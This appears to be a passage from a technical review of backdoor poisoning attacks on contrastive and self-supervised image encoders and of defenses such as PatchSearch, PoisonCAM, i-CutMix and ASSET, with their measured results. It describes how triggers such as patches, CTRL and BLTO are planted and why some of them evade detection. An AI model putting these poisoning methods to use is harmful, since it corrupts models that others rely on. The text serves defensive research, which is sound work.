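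Training a detector on shadow networks worked well for supervised classifiers. Across several kinds of data, the average area under the ROC curve was 97%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But the main experiments used 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow networks per task. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours as the time needed to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning. If a clean one took as long, training 4,096 encoders would take more than 22 years on the same hardware.

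That estimate is probably too pessimistic for small encoders. Xu and colleagues got good results on two image datasets with only 128 shadow networks of each kind, which would reduce the 22 years to about 17 months. The shadow networks didn't need to be very accurate either. The defender trained them on 2% of the data, and the clean CIFAR-10 ones had an accuracy of 39%, compared with 61% for the networks under test. Zheng and colleagues trained 1,200 encoders just to evaluate their method. But for an encoder pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures, training enough shadow networks still looks impractical.

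MNTD also relies on labels to make the backdoored examples it trains on, by stamping triggers on pictures and changing their labels. A version for encoders would have to use attacks that work without labels, and might then recognise only backdoors similar to the ones those attacks create.

### Separate tasks and intertwined ones

The difficulties so far concern missing labels, large triggers and cost. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that there is a deeper one. In their account, a supervised network learns its backdoor largely separately from its ordinary task, and many defenses depend on that separation. A contrastive encoder learns the two together. (They count SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL as contrastive, although BYOL has no negatives.)

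To compare backdoor attacks on supervised and contrastive learning fairly, Li and colleagues describe both with one framework, "trojan learning" (TRL). An attack selects pictures to poison, either from the target class or from all classes, and then applies a trigger. The trigger may be a fixed patch, a change at certain spatial frequencies, or a pattern that a generative network produces for each picture. In most experiments, they poisoned 1% of the training data, all from the target class, and used it to train either a supervised network or a contrastive encoder, both with the ResNet-18 architecture. They chose training lengths that gave the two models similar clean accuracy.

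In supervised training experiments, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases almost to zero within a few epochs. A fixed trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a dog or a truck. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, though the poisoned pictures had a slightly lower loss on the last two.

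The second measurement asks how far poisoned pictures mix with clean ones of the target class. Li and colleagues assembled equal numbers of pictures from every class, plus the same number of poisoned pictures as an extra group. They then took a separate set $T$ of clean target-class pictures and found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each one in the embedding space. The entanglement ratio of a group $c$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to it:

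$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{k\,|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \big|\{x' \in N_k(x) : x' \text{ belongs to } c\}\big|$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours of picture $x$. In supervised networks, the poisoned group had about the same ratio as any unrelated class. The network gave poisoned and clean target-class pictures the same label but kept them in separate parts of its feature space. The ratio was much higher in contrastive encoders. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was around 31%, about the same as for the target class itself. An even spread over 101 groups would give about 1%.

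The explanation lies in the training objectives. A supervised network lowers its loss by giving triggered pictures the right label, and it can do that from the trigger alone, without representing those pictures like others of the target class. A contrastive encoder has no label to connect triggered pictures with the target class, so it has to represent the ordinary content of the poisoned pictures as well as the trigger.

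Li and colleagues tested this by making the trigger stronger. They estimated the mutual information between the embeddings of a picture with and without the trigger, which measures how much of the picture's ordinary content survives. In supervised networks, the mutual information quickly fell to a minimum while the attack's success rate stayed near 100%. In contrastive encoders, the success rate rose and then collapsed as the ordinary content faded, as they had predicted in their earlier work on CTRL. Enlarging a patch trigger had the same effect. With SimCLR, a patch 5 pixels wide succeeded 57.0% of the time and one 10 pixels wide 0.1%. With BYOL and MoCo, the success rates were about 65% at 10 pixels but fell to 2.0% and 18.1%, respectively, at 15 pixels.

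A smaller experiment suggests that the labels cause the difference. Li and colleagues took a backdoored SimCLR encoder and retrained it, along with a classifier, on a few labelled pictures that included new poisoned ones. The loss now fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones, as in ordinary supervised training.

### What happened to the supervised defenses

If the account is right, defenses that depend on the separation should fail against contrastive attacks. Li and colleagues tested several such defenses on CIFAR-10, mainly with SimCLR. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates images whose loss falls unusually fast. SCAn checks whether the embeddings in each class look like a mixture of two groups. STRIP blends other images into an input and flags the input as triggered if the classifier's prediction hardly changes.

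| Defense and measure | Supervised, spread trigger | Contrastive, spread trigger | Supervised, patch | Contrastive, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning: poisoned pictures found when isolating 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| SCAn: poisoned pictures found at 1% false alarms | 66.5% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| STRIP: poisoned pictures found at 1% false alarms | Not given | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
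| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning gives the clearest evidence that defenses made for labelled training fall short, since a random choice of 1% of the data would find about 1% of the poisoned pictures. The loss is still somewhat useful for finding poison. When the method isolated 5% of the data, it found 39.6% of the contrastive poison with the spread trigger, roughly eight times the rate expected by chance.

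The other rows are more mixed. SCAn did nearly as well against the contrastive patch attack as against the supervised one. Neural Cleanse stayed below its threshold of 2 for the spread trigger in both supervised and contrastive training, so that failure has more to do with the trigger than with contrastive learning. STRIP also missed almost all of the supervised patch attack. It became useful only when the attacker poisoned pictures from other classes and changed their labels, in which case it found 30.6%.

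Three more defenses failed in ways that fit the explanation better. Activation clustering splits each class's embeddings into two clusters and flags the class that splits most cleanly. It didn't identify the target class, even though Li and colleagues supplied labels that a real defender would lack. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean pictures. Removing about 240 of them eliminated the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but in the contrastive encoder, accuracy and attack success fell together, and the backdoor persisted until almost all the neurons were removed. Discarding pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence did not look promising either, because poisoned and clean pictures had about the same confidence.

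### Evidence against the pessimistic reading

A defender can still use embeddings to detect poisoned pictures by examining how tightly pictures cluster as well as which class they are near. In the same paper, Li and colleagues noticed that triggered pictures overlap with the target class but lie much closer to one another than clean pictures of any class do. A filter that removed the densest clusters caught 96.6% of the poisoned pictures, but also removed 10.2% of the clean ones. An encoder retrained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 13.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

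Pruning can also work if it uses a different criterion. Channel Lipschitzness pruning needs only the network's weights. For each channel, it computes an upper bound on how much a small change in the input can change the output, then removes channels whose bound is unusually high for their layer. This reduced the contrastive backdoor's success rate to 14.3%, with accuracy at 80.4% after pruning. However, the cutoff has to be chosen more carefully than in a supervised network, because it worked between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations above the layer's mean, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for the supervised backdoor.

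SSL-Cleanse, a scanner by Zheng and colleagues from the same year, shows that trigger inversion can work without labels. It inverts triggers for each cluster of embeddings instead of each label, and accounts for their strength as well as their size. It averaged 84.2% accuracy on encoders backdoored with CTRL, which both supervised scanners had missed. In its best result, with SimCLR on ImageNet-100, it detected 46 of 50 backdoored encoders but also flagged 8 of 50 clean ones.

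More recent defenses such as DeDe (2024) and BackdoorIDS (2026) give another reason to doubt the pessimistic reading. They test single pictures while the encoder is in use, so they don't need poisoned and clean training pictures to separate.

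## Finding poisoned images by clustering and patch search

PatchSearch, a defense that Tejankar and colleagues proposed in 2023, is for the party that holds the pretraining images and suspects that some of them carry a patch trigger. It relies on two assumptions. The first is that an encoder trained on the poisoned data places the poisoned images close together, as Saha and colleagues had already observed, so a clustering algorithm should put them in the same few clusters. The second is that the encoder groups these images more because of the patch than because of the dogs or trucks around it. If so, pasting the patch from a poisoned image onto an unrelated one should move the unrelated image to the same cluster, while pasting a square of ordinary fur or sky should rarely do this.

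The defender first trains an encoder on the whole suspect dataset, including the poisoned images. K-means then divides the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, each with a centre $\mu_c$, the mean of its members. ImageNet-100 has 127,000 training images, so the average cluster holds 127, and the 650 poisoned images in the usual test would fill about five clusters.

### Locating and testing a suspicious patch

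To guess where in an image a trigger might be, PatchSearch uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most raise a classifier's score for a class. The late layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each feature occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score $s_c$ for class $c$ responds to each map $A^k$, and adds up the maps with these responses as weights:

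$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, and $H$ is the resulting heatmap.

An encoder trained without labels has no class scores. PatchSearch therefore uses the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the centre of its own cluster:

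$$s_c(x) = \frac{f(x)^\top \mu_c}{\|f(x)\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

The heatmap shows which part of the image puts it in that cluster. In a poisoned image, this should be the trigger. PatchSearch cuts out the hottest square, which is 60 pixels wide by default, slightly larger than the 50-pixel trigger in the tests.

Every image has a hottest square, though, and in a clean picture of a dog it may just be the face. PatchSearch therefore pastes the square $t$ on 1,000 other images, the flip test set $X^f$, and counts how many of them move to the cluster $y$ that the square came from:

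$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \big|\{x' \in X^f : C(x') \neq y \ \text{and}\ C(x' \oplus t) = y\}\big|$$

$C$ gives the cluster of an image, and $x' \oplus t$ is image $x'$ with the square pasted on it. The test images are the ones closest to their cluster centres, because these are the hardest to move to another cluster. The method tolerates a few poisoned images among them, so the defender doesn't need a trusted set.

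Reducing the flip test set from 1,000 images to 316 did not hurt detection, but reducing it to 10 did. Tejankar and colleagues checked how many of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. With either 1,000 or 316 test images, the share was 80% for the target "ambulance" and 100% for "Rottweiler". With 10, the shares fell to 5% and 55%.

### Searching the dataset without scoring all of it

Scoring one image takes about 1,000 passes through the encoder, so scoring the whole dataset would take 127 million. PatchSearch saves most of this work by giving up early on clusters that look harmless. In each round, it scores two random images from every remaining cluster and rates the cluster by its highest-scoring image. It then drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest ratings, and repeats this until none are left. The number of images it scores is

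$$2{,}000 + 1{,}500 + 1{,}125 + \dots = \frac{2{,}000}{1 - 0.75} = 8{,}000$$

or about 6% of the dataset. A cluster that PatchSearch drops in the first round contributes only two images to this total, while one that survives to the end, after about 24 rounds, contributes nearly 50.

Scoring fewer images than this is risky. For "ambulance", dropping about half of the clusters in each round reduced the share of real poison in the top 20 from 80% to 45%. Dropping only 17% raised it to 100% but required scoring 9.4% of the dataset. When the search used 100 large clusters instead of 1,000 small ones and still sampled two images from each, the top 20 contained no poison at any pruning rate. Two samples from a cluster of more than a thousand images can easily miss the poisoned ones, and the search may then drop the cluster permanently.

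### From 20 patches to a filter

The search gives the defender a few very suspicious images but leaves 119,000 images unscored. Scoring those too would not be enough, because for some targets many clean images scored as high as poisoned ones. PatchSearch instead trains a small image classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring patches. It pastes these patches on training images at random positions and in sizes from 20 to 80 pixels, and the classifier learns to tell the altered images from the originals.

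Some of those originals contain the attacker's trigger, so their "clean" label is wrong. To limit the damage, PatchSearch leaves out the most suspicious images, alters the rest heavily during training, and stops training early. It uses the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring images in place of the labelled validation set that early stopping normally requires. PatchSearch averages the predictions of five such classifiers to flag poisoned images. The defender then discards every flagged image and trains a new encoder on the rest.

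In the BYOL experiment, the filter caught 98.0% of the poisoned images (its recall), and 58.8% of the images it discarded were poisoned (its precision). It therefore caught 637 of the 650 poisoned images and discarded about $637 / 0.588 \approx 1{,}083$ images in all, close to the measured average of 1,115. The defender lost fewer than 500 clean images, about 0.4% of the dataset.

The table gives averages over ten targets. An encoder trained on clean data has a success rate of about 0.5% in all three set-ups.

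| Encoder and poison rate | Recall | Precision | Images removed | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B with MoCo v3, 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B with MoCo v3, 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 | 51.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 with BYOL, 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 | 42.0% | 0.7% |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, and MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. The few poisoned images the filter missed did little harm, which fits Saha and colleagues' earlier finding that about 65 poisoned images had almost no effect.

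PatchSearch also caught 99.7% of the poisoned images in the earlier attack on dishes from Food101, and errors caused by the trigger fell from 3,127 to 32. On CIFAR-10, discarding the most suspicious 10% of clusters removed all the poison without the classifier. The attack's success rate fell from 61.9% to 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for an encoder trained on clean data.

### What the search costs

A defender who runs PatchSearch does not know whether the dataset is poisoned. In the test on clean data mentioned earlier, the filter discarded about 6,000 images, and retraining on the rest lowered accuracy on images with a patch from 64.6% to 63.2%. The filter discarded several times as many images here as in the poisoned datasets, presumably because the 20 patches showed ordinary things and the classifier learned to flag every image that contained something similar. The number of discarded images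 is therefore a poor sign of poisoning. Looking at the 20 patches is a better check, because the same coloured square turning up repeatedly would be hard to miss.

The search took 1.5 hours for ViT-B on four graphics cards, compared with about 16 hours for training the encoder. But the defender has to train two encoders, one for the search and one to use. Tejankar and colleagues suggest stopping the first one early, once its backdoor is roughly as strong as it will get, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that strength. With BYOL and the target "Rottweiler", 60 of the 200 epochs would have been enough. With "ambulance", the trigger caused 285 errors after 60 epochs and 1,042 after 100, so stopping at 60 might have been too early.

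The defender also doesn't know how large the trigger is, so the search may use squares of the wrong size. Hardly any of these squares capture the trigger properly, and most images get similar scores. When the size is right, a few images score far above the rest. Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores have the largest relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

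Suppose one patch size gives all 8,000 images scores between 4 and 6. The relative standard deviation is at most about 0.2. If another size gives 40 images a score of 500 and the others a score of 5, the relative standard deviation is about 4.7, and the defender should choose that size. In the experiments, which covered widths from 10 to 200 pixels, the size with the largest relative standard deviation always put the most poisoned images in the top 20. That size was near 50 pixels, the true width of the trigger. However, each additional size requires another search.

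### Large, repeated and spread triggers

The size rule let PatchSearch handle triggers larger than the standard one. With BYOL and "Rottweiler", it reduced the success rate of a 75-pixel trigger from 32.0% to 0.5%. A 100-pixel trigger covers about a fifth of the image, and its success rate fell from about 50% to 0.7%. PatchSearch also worked when the attacker pasted the standard trigger five times on each poisoned image. With ViT-B, it reduced the errors toward the target from 1,997 to 42, probably because each copy still works alone and the search only has to find one.

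Tejankar and colleagues assume that the trigger is smaller than the objects in the images. They did not test a trigger as large as the object, but it would cause trouble because the defender would have to cut out squares large enough to hold a whole object, such as a dog. Pasting a dog over the middle of another picture may well move that picture to a cluster of dogs, so clean images would get high scores too.

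A spread trigger violates the second part of the premise, because there is no patch to cut out. A 60-pixel square from an image poisoned with CTRL, which adds a faint ripple of colour, contains some of the ripple. But when PatchSearch pastes that square on another image, the ripple covers only about 7% of that image. Tejankar and colleagues tested only patch triggers, so it is unknown whether this would move the image to another cluster.

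CTRL may not be the best attack for settling it. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, which introduced the BLTO attack, reports that CTRL's success rate on ImageNet-100 fell from 35.6% to 1.0% when the victim added Gaussian blur to the random alterations used in training. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, where blur reduced CTRL's success rate from 40.1% to 11.2%. Blur may also explain why CTRL failed with MoCo v2 when Dai and colleagues re-ran it. In such a set-up, a low success rate after filtering would be weak evidence that the filtering worked, since there was hardly a backdoor to remove.

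BLTO is harder to detect because its trigger varies from image to image. A generative network adds a faint pattern to the whole image, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The triggered images also overlap with the target class in the embedding space. PatchSearch would therefore find neither a common patch nor a cluster made up mostly of poisoned images. According to *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), the attack succeeds between 96% and 99.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, and blur does not weaken it.

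### A backdoor too weak to find

PatchSearch looks for the trigger by its effect on the encoder, so it needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. When Tejankar and colleagues used ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 for the search, only 52.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned, compared with 99.5% for the same architecture with BYOL.

An attack that is too weak for the search to find can still do harm. With MoCo v2, the average success rate was 14.2%, but it ranged from 2% for the target "ambulance" to 38% for "tabby cat". Tejankar and colleagues therefore filtered the dataset with ViT-B and MoCo v3, which learn the backdoor more readily, and then trained ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 on the remaining images. This lowered the success rate to 0.8%. For the same reason, they trained the search encoder without i-CutMix, an augmentation that weakens backdoors. A defender should search with an encoder that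 is easy to backdoor, even if the final encoder is harder to backdoor.

### A patch attack that the search mostly misses

The Noisy Alignment attack uses an ordinary 50-pixel patch as its trigger, but each poisoned image places a photograph of the target class beside an unrelated picture with the trigger in its centre. Random crops then pair the trigger with the target class.

Chen and colleagues tested PatchSearch against this attack on ImageNet-100, with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

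| Training method | Images removed | Recall | Precision | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 38,710 | 46.3% | 0.8% | 84.8% | 61.0% |
| SimSiam | 28,666 | 49.1% | 1.2% | 97.1% | 77.1% |

With MoCo v2, the filter discarded about 30% of the dataset. Discarding that many images at random would have caught about 30% of the poisoned ones, so the filter's recall of 46.3% is only modestly better than chance. A weak backdoor can't explain the low recall, because the attack succeeded far more often than the ones PatchSearch had stopped.

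Chen and colleagues do not explain the failure. The photograph of the target class, rather than the trigger, may determine which cluster a composite image falls into. Grad-CAM would then highlight the dog or truck in that photograph, and a classifier trained on such patches would flag thousands of clean images, as happened here. If so, PatchSearch works only if the trigger is a patch and that patch is the main thing the poisoned images have in common.

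An independent test supports the original results against more conventional patch attacks. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) applied PatchSearch to the usual attack on one class and to two attacks that don't use the images' labels. The patch was one-sixth of the image's width and height. On ImageNet-100, the att
success rates after filtering were 1.7% for the usual attack and 2.4% for the other two.

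### Masking the image instead of using Grad-CAM

PatchSearch did less well in a second independent test. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, ran the published code on ViT-B with MoCo v3, the same set-up the original paper used. For "Rottweiler", only 10% of the top 20 patches contained the trigger, compared with the 100% that Tejankar and colleagues had reported. The backdoor was not weak this time, with a success rate of 63.9% before filtering. In the examples Qian and colleagues show, the Grad-CAM heatmaps are diffuse and often highlight something other than the trigger.

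Their own method, PoisonCAM, finds the trigger by covering parts of the image. It makes 256 copies of each image, blacks out a 60-pixel square at a random position in each copy, and checks which cluster the copy falls into. Most squares miss the trigger, so most copies stay in one cluster, $\eta^*$. If a copy moves to a different cluster, its square probably covered something important. Each square $j$ gets a score:

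$$a_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if copy } j \text{ leaves } \eta^* \\ d_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_j$ is the copy's distance from its cluster centre, rescaled so that the 256 distances run from 0 to 1. PoisonCAM then averages, for every pixel, the scores of the squares that covered it:

$$A = \frac{\sum_j a_j m_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

The mask $m_j$ is 1 inside square $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The part of the image with the highest total in $A$ becomes the candidate patch. The flip test, cluster pruning and patch classifier that follow are almost the same as in PatchSearch.

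The distance term matters because a random square rarely covers the whole trigger. In a 224×224-pixel image, a 60-pixel square completely covers a given 50-pixel trigger about 0.24% of the time, which is less than once in 256 attempts on average. About 60 of the 256 squares will overlap it partly. These may not move the image to another cluster, but they can push it away from the centre of its current one.

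Masking takes 256 passes through the encoder per image, while Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass. The difference matters less because the flip test takes 1,000 passes per image in both methods.

For the target "Rottweiler", PoisonCAM raised the share of real triggers among the top 20 patches from 10% to 95%. The next table shows averages over ten targets at a poison rate of 0.5%. Before filtering, the attack success rate was 34.5% in the original test and 38.8% in the experiments by Qian and colleagues.

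| Method | Recall | Precision | Images removed | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, original test | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | 0.8% |
| PatchSearch, re-run | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 | 4.8% |
| PoisonCAM | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 | 0.7% |

PoisonCAM performs much better than the re-run of PatchSearch but almost the same as PatchSearch's original results. The evidence for its advantage therefore depends on which PatchSearch result is more typical, and nobody has explained why the two differ. Masking may locate triggers more reliably than Grad-CAM across encoders, but do no better on those where Grad-CAM works.

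PatchSearch still helped in the re-run. For "Rottweiler", only two of the classifier's 20 examples were genuine triggers, but the attack's success rate fell from 63.9% to 0.4%. The poor examples mainly caused the filter to discard clean data. It removed about 10% of the dataset on average, and clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.9%, compared with 69.7% under PoisonCAM. The filter also missed too much of the poison for two targets, leaving success rates of 24.5% for "laptop" and 15.1% for "pirate ship". PoisonCAM reduced these to 2.4% and 0.2%.

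### The 2026 re-run and its clean images

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reran PatchSearch as a baseline for DEFUSE, their detector that tries to rebuild an image from its embedding. They poisoned 1% of the data and allowed each defense to discard at most 10%. They also tested PatchSearch with and without its patch classifier, which shows how much the classifier contributes.

For the standard patch attack on ResNet-18 with SimSiam, the search alone had a recall of 23.1%, only about twice what discarding 10% at random would achieve. After retraining, the attack succeeded 58.1% of the time, slightly more than the 51.2% without a defense. Adding the classifier raised recall to 98.3% and lowered the success rate to 0.9%.

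PatchSearch includes a classifier, and the search was only meant to supply it with 20 good examples, so the 23.1% figure doesn't describe the method as designed. To reach 98.3%, Chen and colleagues trained the classifier with 10,000 clean images, equal to about 8% of ImageNet-100, whereas the original classifier learned from the suspect dataset itself. A defender with no trusted images can't repeat their experiment and has to rely on the original result of 98% to 99% and the lower 84.4% that Qian and colleagues measured.

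Clean images did not always make PatchSearch effective. Chen and colleagues also tried it on the image-text model CLIP, with an attack that puts a patch on some training images and changes their captions to describe the target class. The search alone found 11.5% of the poisoned images, hardly better than chance, and adding the classifier raised this only to 26.9%. The retrained model still classified 93.0% of triggered images as the target class.

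## Filtering and training changes that do not look for a patch

A defender who pretrains an encoder on scraped images usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and PatchSearch can only help if the trigger is a patch. The defender can instead change the training so that the encoder learns the backdoor poorly, or look for images that behave differently from the rest during training. Neither approach depends on the trigger's shape.

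### Pasting in pieces of other images

Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, a change to the random alterations used in training. It cuts a random piece out of image $j$ and pastes it on image $i$. The mixed image $\tilde{x}$ shows parts of two images, so the encoder has to match it to both:

$$\ell_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\ell(\tilde{x}, i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde{x}, j)$$

Here $\ell(\tilde{x}, i)$ is the usual loss with image $i$ as the right answer, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that still belongs to image $i$. If the pasted piece covers 30% of the image, the match with image $i$ has weight 0.7 and the other has weight 0.3.

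Tejankar and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which part of the method weakens the backdoor. They used ViT-B with MoCo v3, a poison rate of 0.5% and the target "Rottweiler".

| Change to training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Errors toward target, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasted pieces, ordinary loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
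| Black box instead of a piece | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
| Random noise instead of a piece | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

The pasted pieces suppress the backdoor, while the weighted loss mainly improves accuracy. Without the weighted loss, the trigger caused even fewer errors.

Covering part of an image with a black box made almost no difference, even though the box sometimes hides the trigger, as a pasted piece does. Hiding the trigger therefore can't be the main reason i-CutMix works. Tejankar and colleagues believe that the pasted pieces force the encoder to judge an image as a whole. With a black box, everything still visible belongs to the same image, so the encoder can find the match from one distinctive square. If pieces of other images have been pasted in, that square may come from the wrong image.

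Another possible explanation is that a piece cut from a poisoned image can carry the trigger onto an image of something else, which weakens the exclusive link between the trigger and the target class. Black boxes and noise cannot do this either, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Other measurements support the idea that i-CutMix makes encoders rely less on small regions. Tejankar and colleagues tested encoders with no backdoor. They cut the most influential patch out of each clean training image, counted how many other images it could move to its own cluster, and added up the highest count from each class. With i-CutMix, this total fell by 71.3% for ResNet-18 with BYOL and by 45.4% for ViT-B with MoCo v3. Pasting the trigger on test images lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B with no backdoor by 1.2 points with i-CutMix and by 5.9 points without it.

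The next table gives averages over ten targets. An honest encoder has a success rate of 0.3–0.7%.

| Encoder and poison rate | Success rate, no defense | Success rate, i-CutMix | Success rate, i-CutMix and PatchSearch | Clean accuracy without and with i-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B with MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 70.6%, 75.6% |
| ViT-B with MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 70.7%, 75.5% |
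| ResNet-18 with MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 50.0%, 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 with BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 66.5%, 67.0% |

i-CutMix needs no trusted images and raises clean accuracy, so a defender has good reason to use it even without suspecting an attack. But it leaves a weak backdoor and does not reveal whether the data was poisoned. All these tests used patch triggers. CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, so an encoder that has learned to rely less on small regions may still learn it.

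A defender can also change how training crops the images. Some attacks depend on random crops to pair the trigger with the target class. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) introduces one such attack and proposes "localized cropping" as a simple defense.

### Pretraining by filling in hidden parts

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, had already looked resistant to the patch attack. But it was the only network that Saha and colleagues retrained in full, and it was a vision transformer, while most of the methods they compared it with used ResNet-18.

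Tejankar and colleagues removed both differences by retraining two ViT-B encoders in the same way: a backdoored MAE encoder without any defense and a MoCo v3 encoder defended with PatchSearch and i-CutMix. They averaged the results over four targets.

| Encoder | Labelled data used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Errors toward target, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, undefended | 1% | 65.7% | 53.8% | 98 |
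| MoCo v3, defended | 1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 17 |
| MAE, undefended | 10% | 84.0% | 75.6% | 40 |
| MoCo v3, defended | 10% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 11 |

This shows that a defended MoCo v3 encoder is a better choice than an undefended MAE encoder, particularly when labels are scarce. It doesn't show that MAE is easy to backdoor. An undefended MoCo v3 encoder still averaged 686 errors toward the target after the whole network was retrained, seven times as many as MAE, although the MoCo v3 average covers ten targets and the MAE average covers four.

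The accuracy gap also depends on the number of labels. Among publicly released encoders pretrained on the full ImageNet, MAE reached 51.5% and MoCo v3 reached 64.5% after retraining on 1% of the labels. With all the labels, MAE was slightly ahead, at 83.5% against 83.0%.

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give further evidence from CIFAR-10 in *ASSET*. They trained only the last layer on labelled images, so retraining cannot explain MAE's resistance in their test. Their patch attacks placed either a checkerboard or a coloured square on half of the target class's images. CTRL poisoned 1% of the data.

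| Training method | Errors, no attack | Errors, checkerboard | Errors, coloured square | Success rate, CTRL | Clean accuracy, CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 79 | 403 | 434 | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 83 | 411 | 374 | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| BYOL | 50 | 455 | 446 | 39.7% | 85.5% |
| MAE | 70 | 83 | 104 | 15.9% | 87.2% |

MAE had the highest clean accuracy here, so its resistance isn't simply a sign of a poor encoder, as it may have been for Jigsaw and RotNet. The result fits the hypothesis of Saha and colleagues that the patch attack works by pulling two views of an image together. But CTRL raised the attack success rate against MAE from 1.6% to 15.9%. Choosing MAE therefore reduces the risk from both kinds of trigger but doesn't eliminate it for spread triggers.

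### Making poisoned images behave differently

In contrastive training, the loss does not distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. ASSET, which Pan and colleagues propose, therefore trains a separate detector network to give the two kinds of image different outputs. It needs a small set of trusted images, 1,000 in the experiments, but no labels.

The detector gives $k$ output values for each image. ASSET measures how much these values vary:

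$$V(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is output $i$ for image $x$, and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average output. Training alternates between lowering $V$ on a batch of trusted images, which makes each image's outputs nearly equal, and raising $V$ on a batch from the suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel for clean images in the suspect dataset, because these images resemble the trusted ones. Poisoned images end up with a high $V$ because nothing cancels the increase.

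This simple version works poorly when only a few images carry the trigger, because batches are then almost entirely clean and the step that raises $V$ acts mostly on clean images. It also works poorly against attacks that need many epochs to take effect, such as CTRL. The detector then has to train for so long that it memorises which images are trusted and which are suspect, and gives even clean suspect images a high $V$.

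ASSET therefore picks out the most suspicious images in each batch and raises $V$ only on those. To find them, it takes embeddings from an encoder trained on the suspect data and trains a small two-layer network to tell suspect images from trusted ones. The network can do this confidently for many poisoned images but not for clean ones, which look alike in both sets. ASSET keeps only the clear outliers, because a few false alarms here would weaken the separation.

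ASSET sets the final cutoff without making the defender guess the poison rate, but it assumes that the attacker poisoned at most half of the dataset. It leaves out the half of the images with the highest $V$, fits a normal distribution to the $V$ values of the rest, and flags every image whose $V$ is extremely unlikely under that distribution.

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, ASSET found 91.5% of the images poisoned with a checkerboard, 96.0% of those with a coloured square and 97.4% of those poisoned with CTRL. In the CTRL test, it caught 487 of 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 340 of 49,500 clean ones. Beatrix, a detector that was made for supervised training and looks for unusual statistics in the embeddings, found 73.4% of the CTRL images but less than 3% of the images with either patch.

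After filtering and retraining, CTRL's success rate was 2.5% with SimCLR and at most 4.4% with the other three training methods. For SimCLR without a defense, the paper reports 81.4% in one table and 61.4% in another. Errors caused by the coloured square fell from 434 to 87, close to the 79 for an encoder trained on clean data. The patch attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defense, so ASSET can find poison that produces only a weak backdoor, which PatchSearch failed to do with MoCo v2.

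The detector can be used without knowing how many classes a later classifier will have. In the CTRL test, it found 92.6% to 97.4% of the poisoned images with 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 outputs, though with 1,000 outputs false alarms rose to 2.8% of the clean images.

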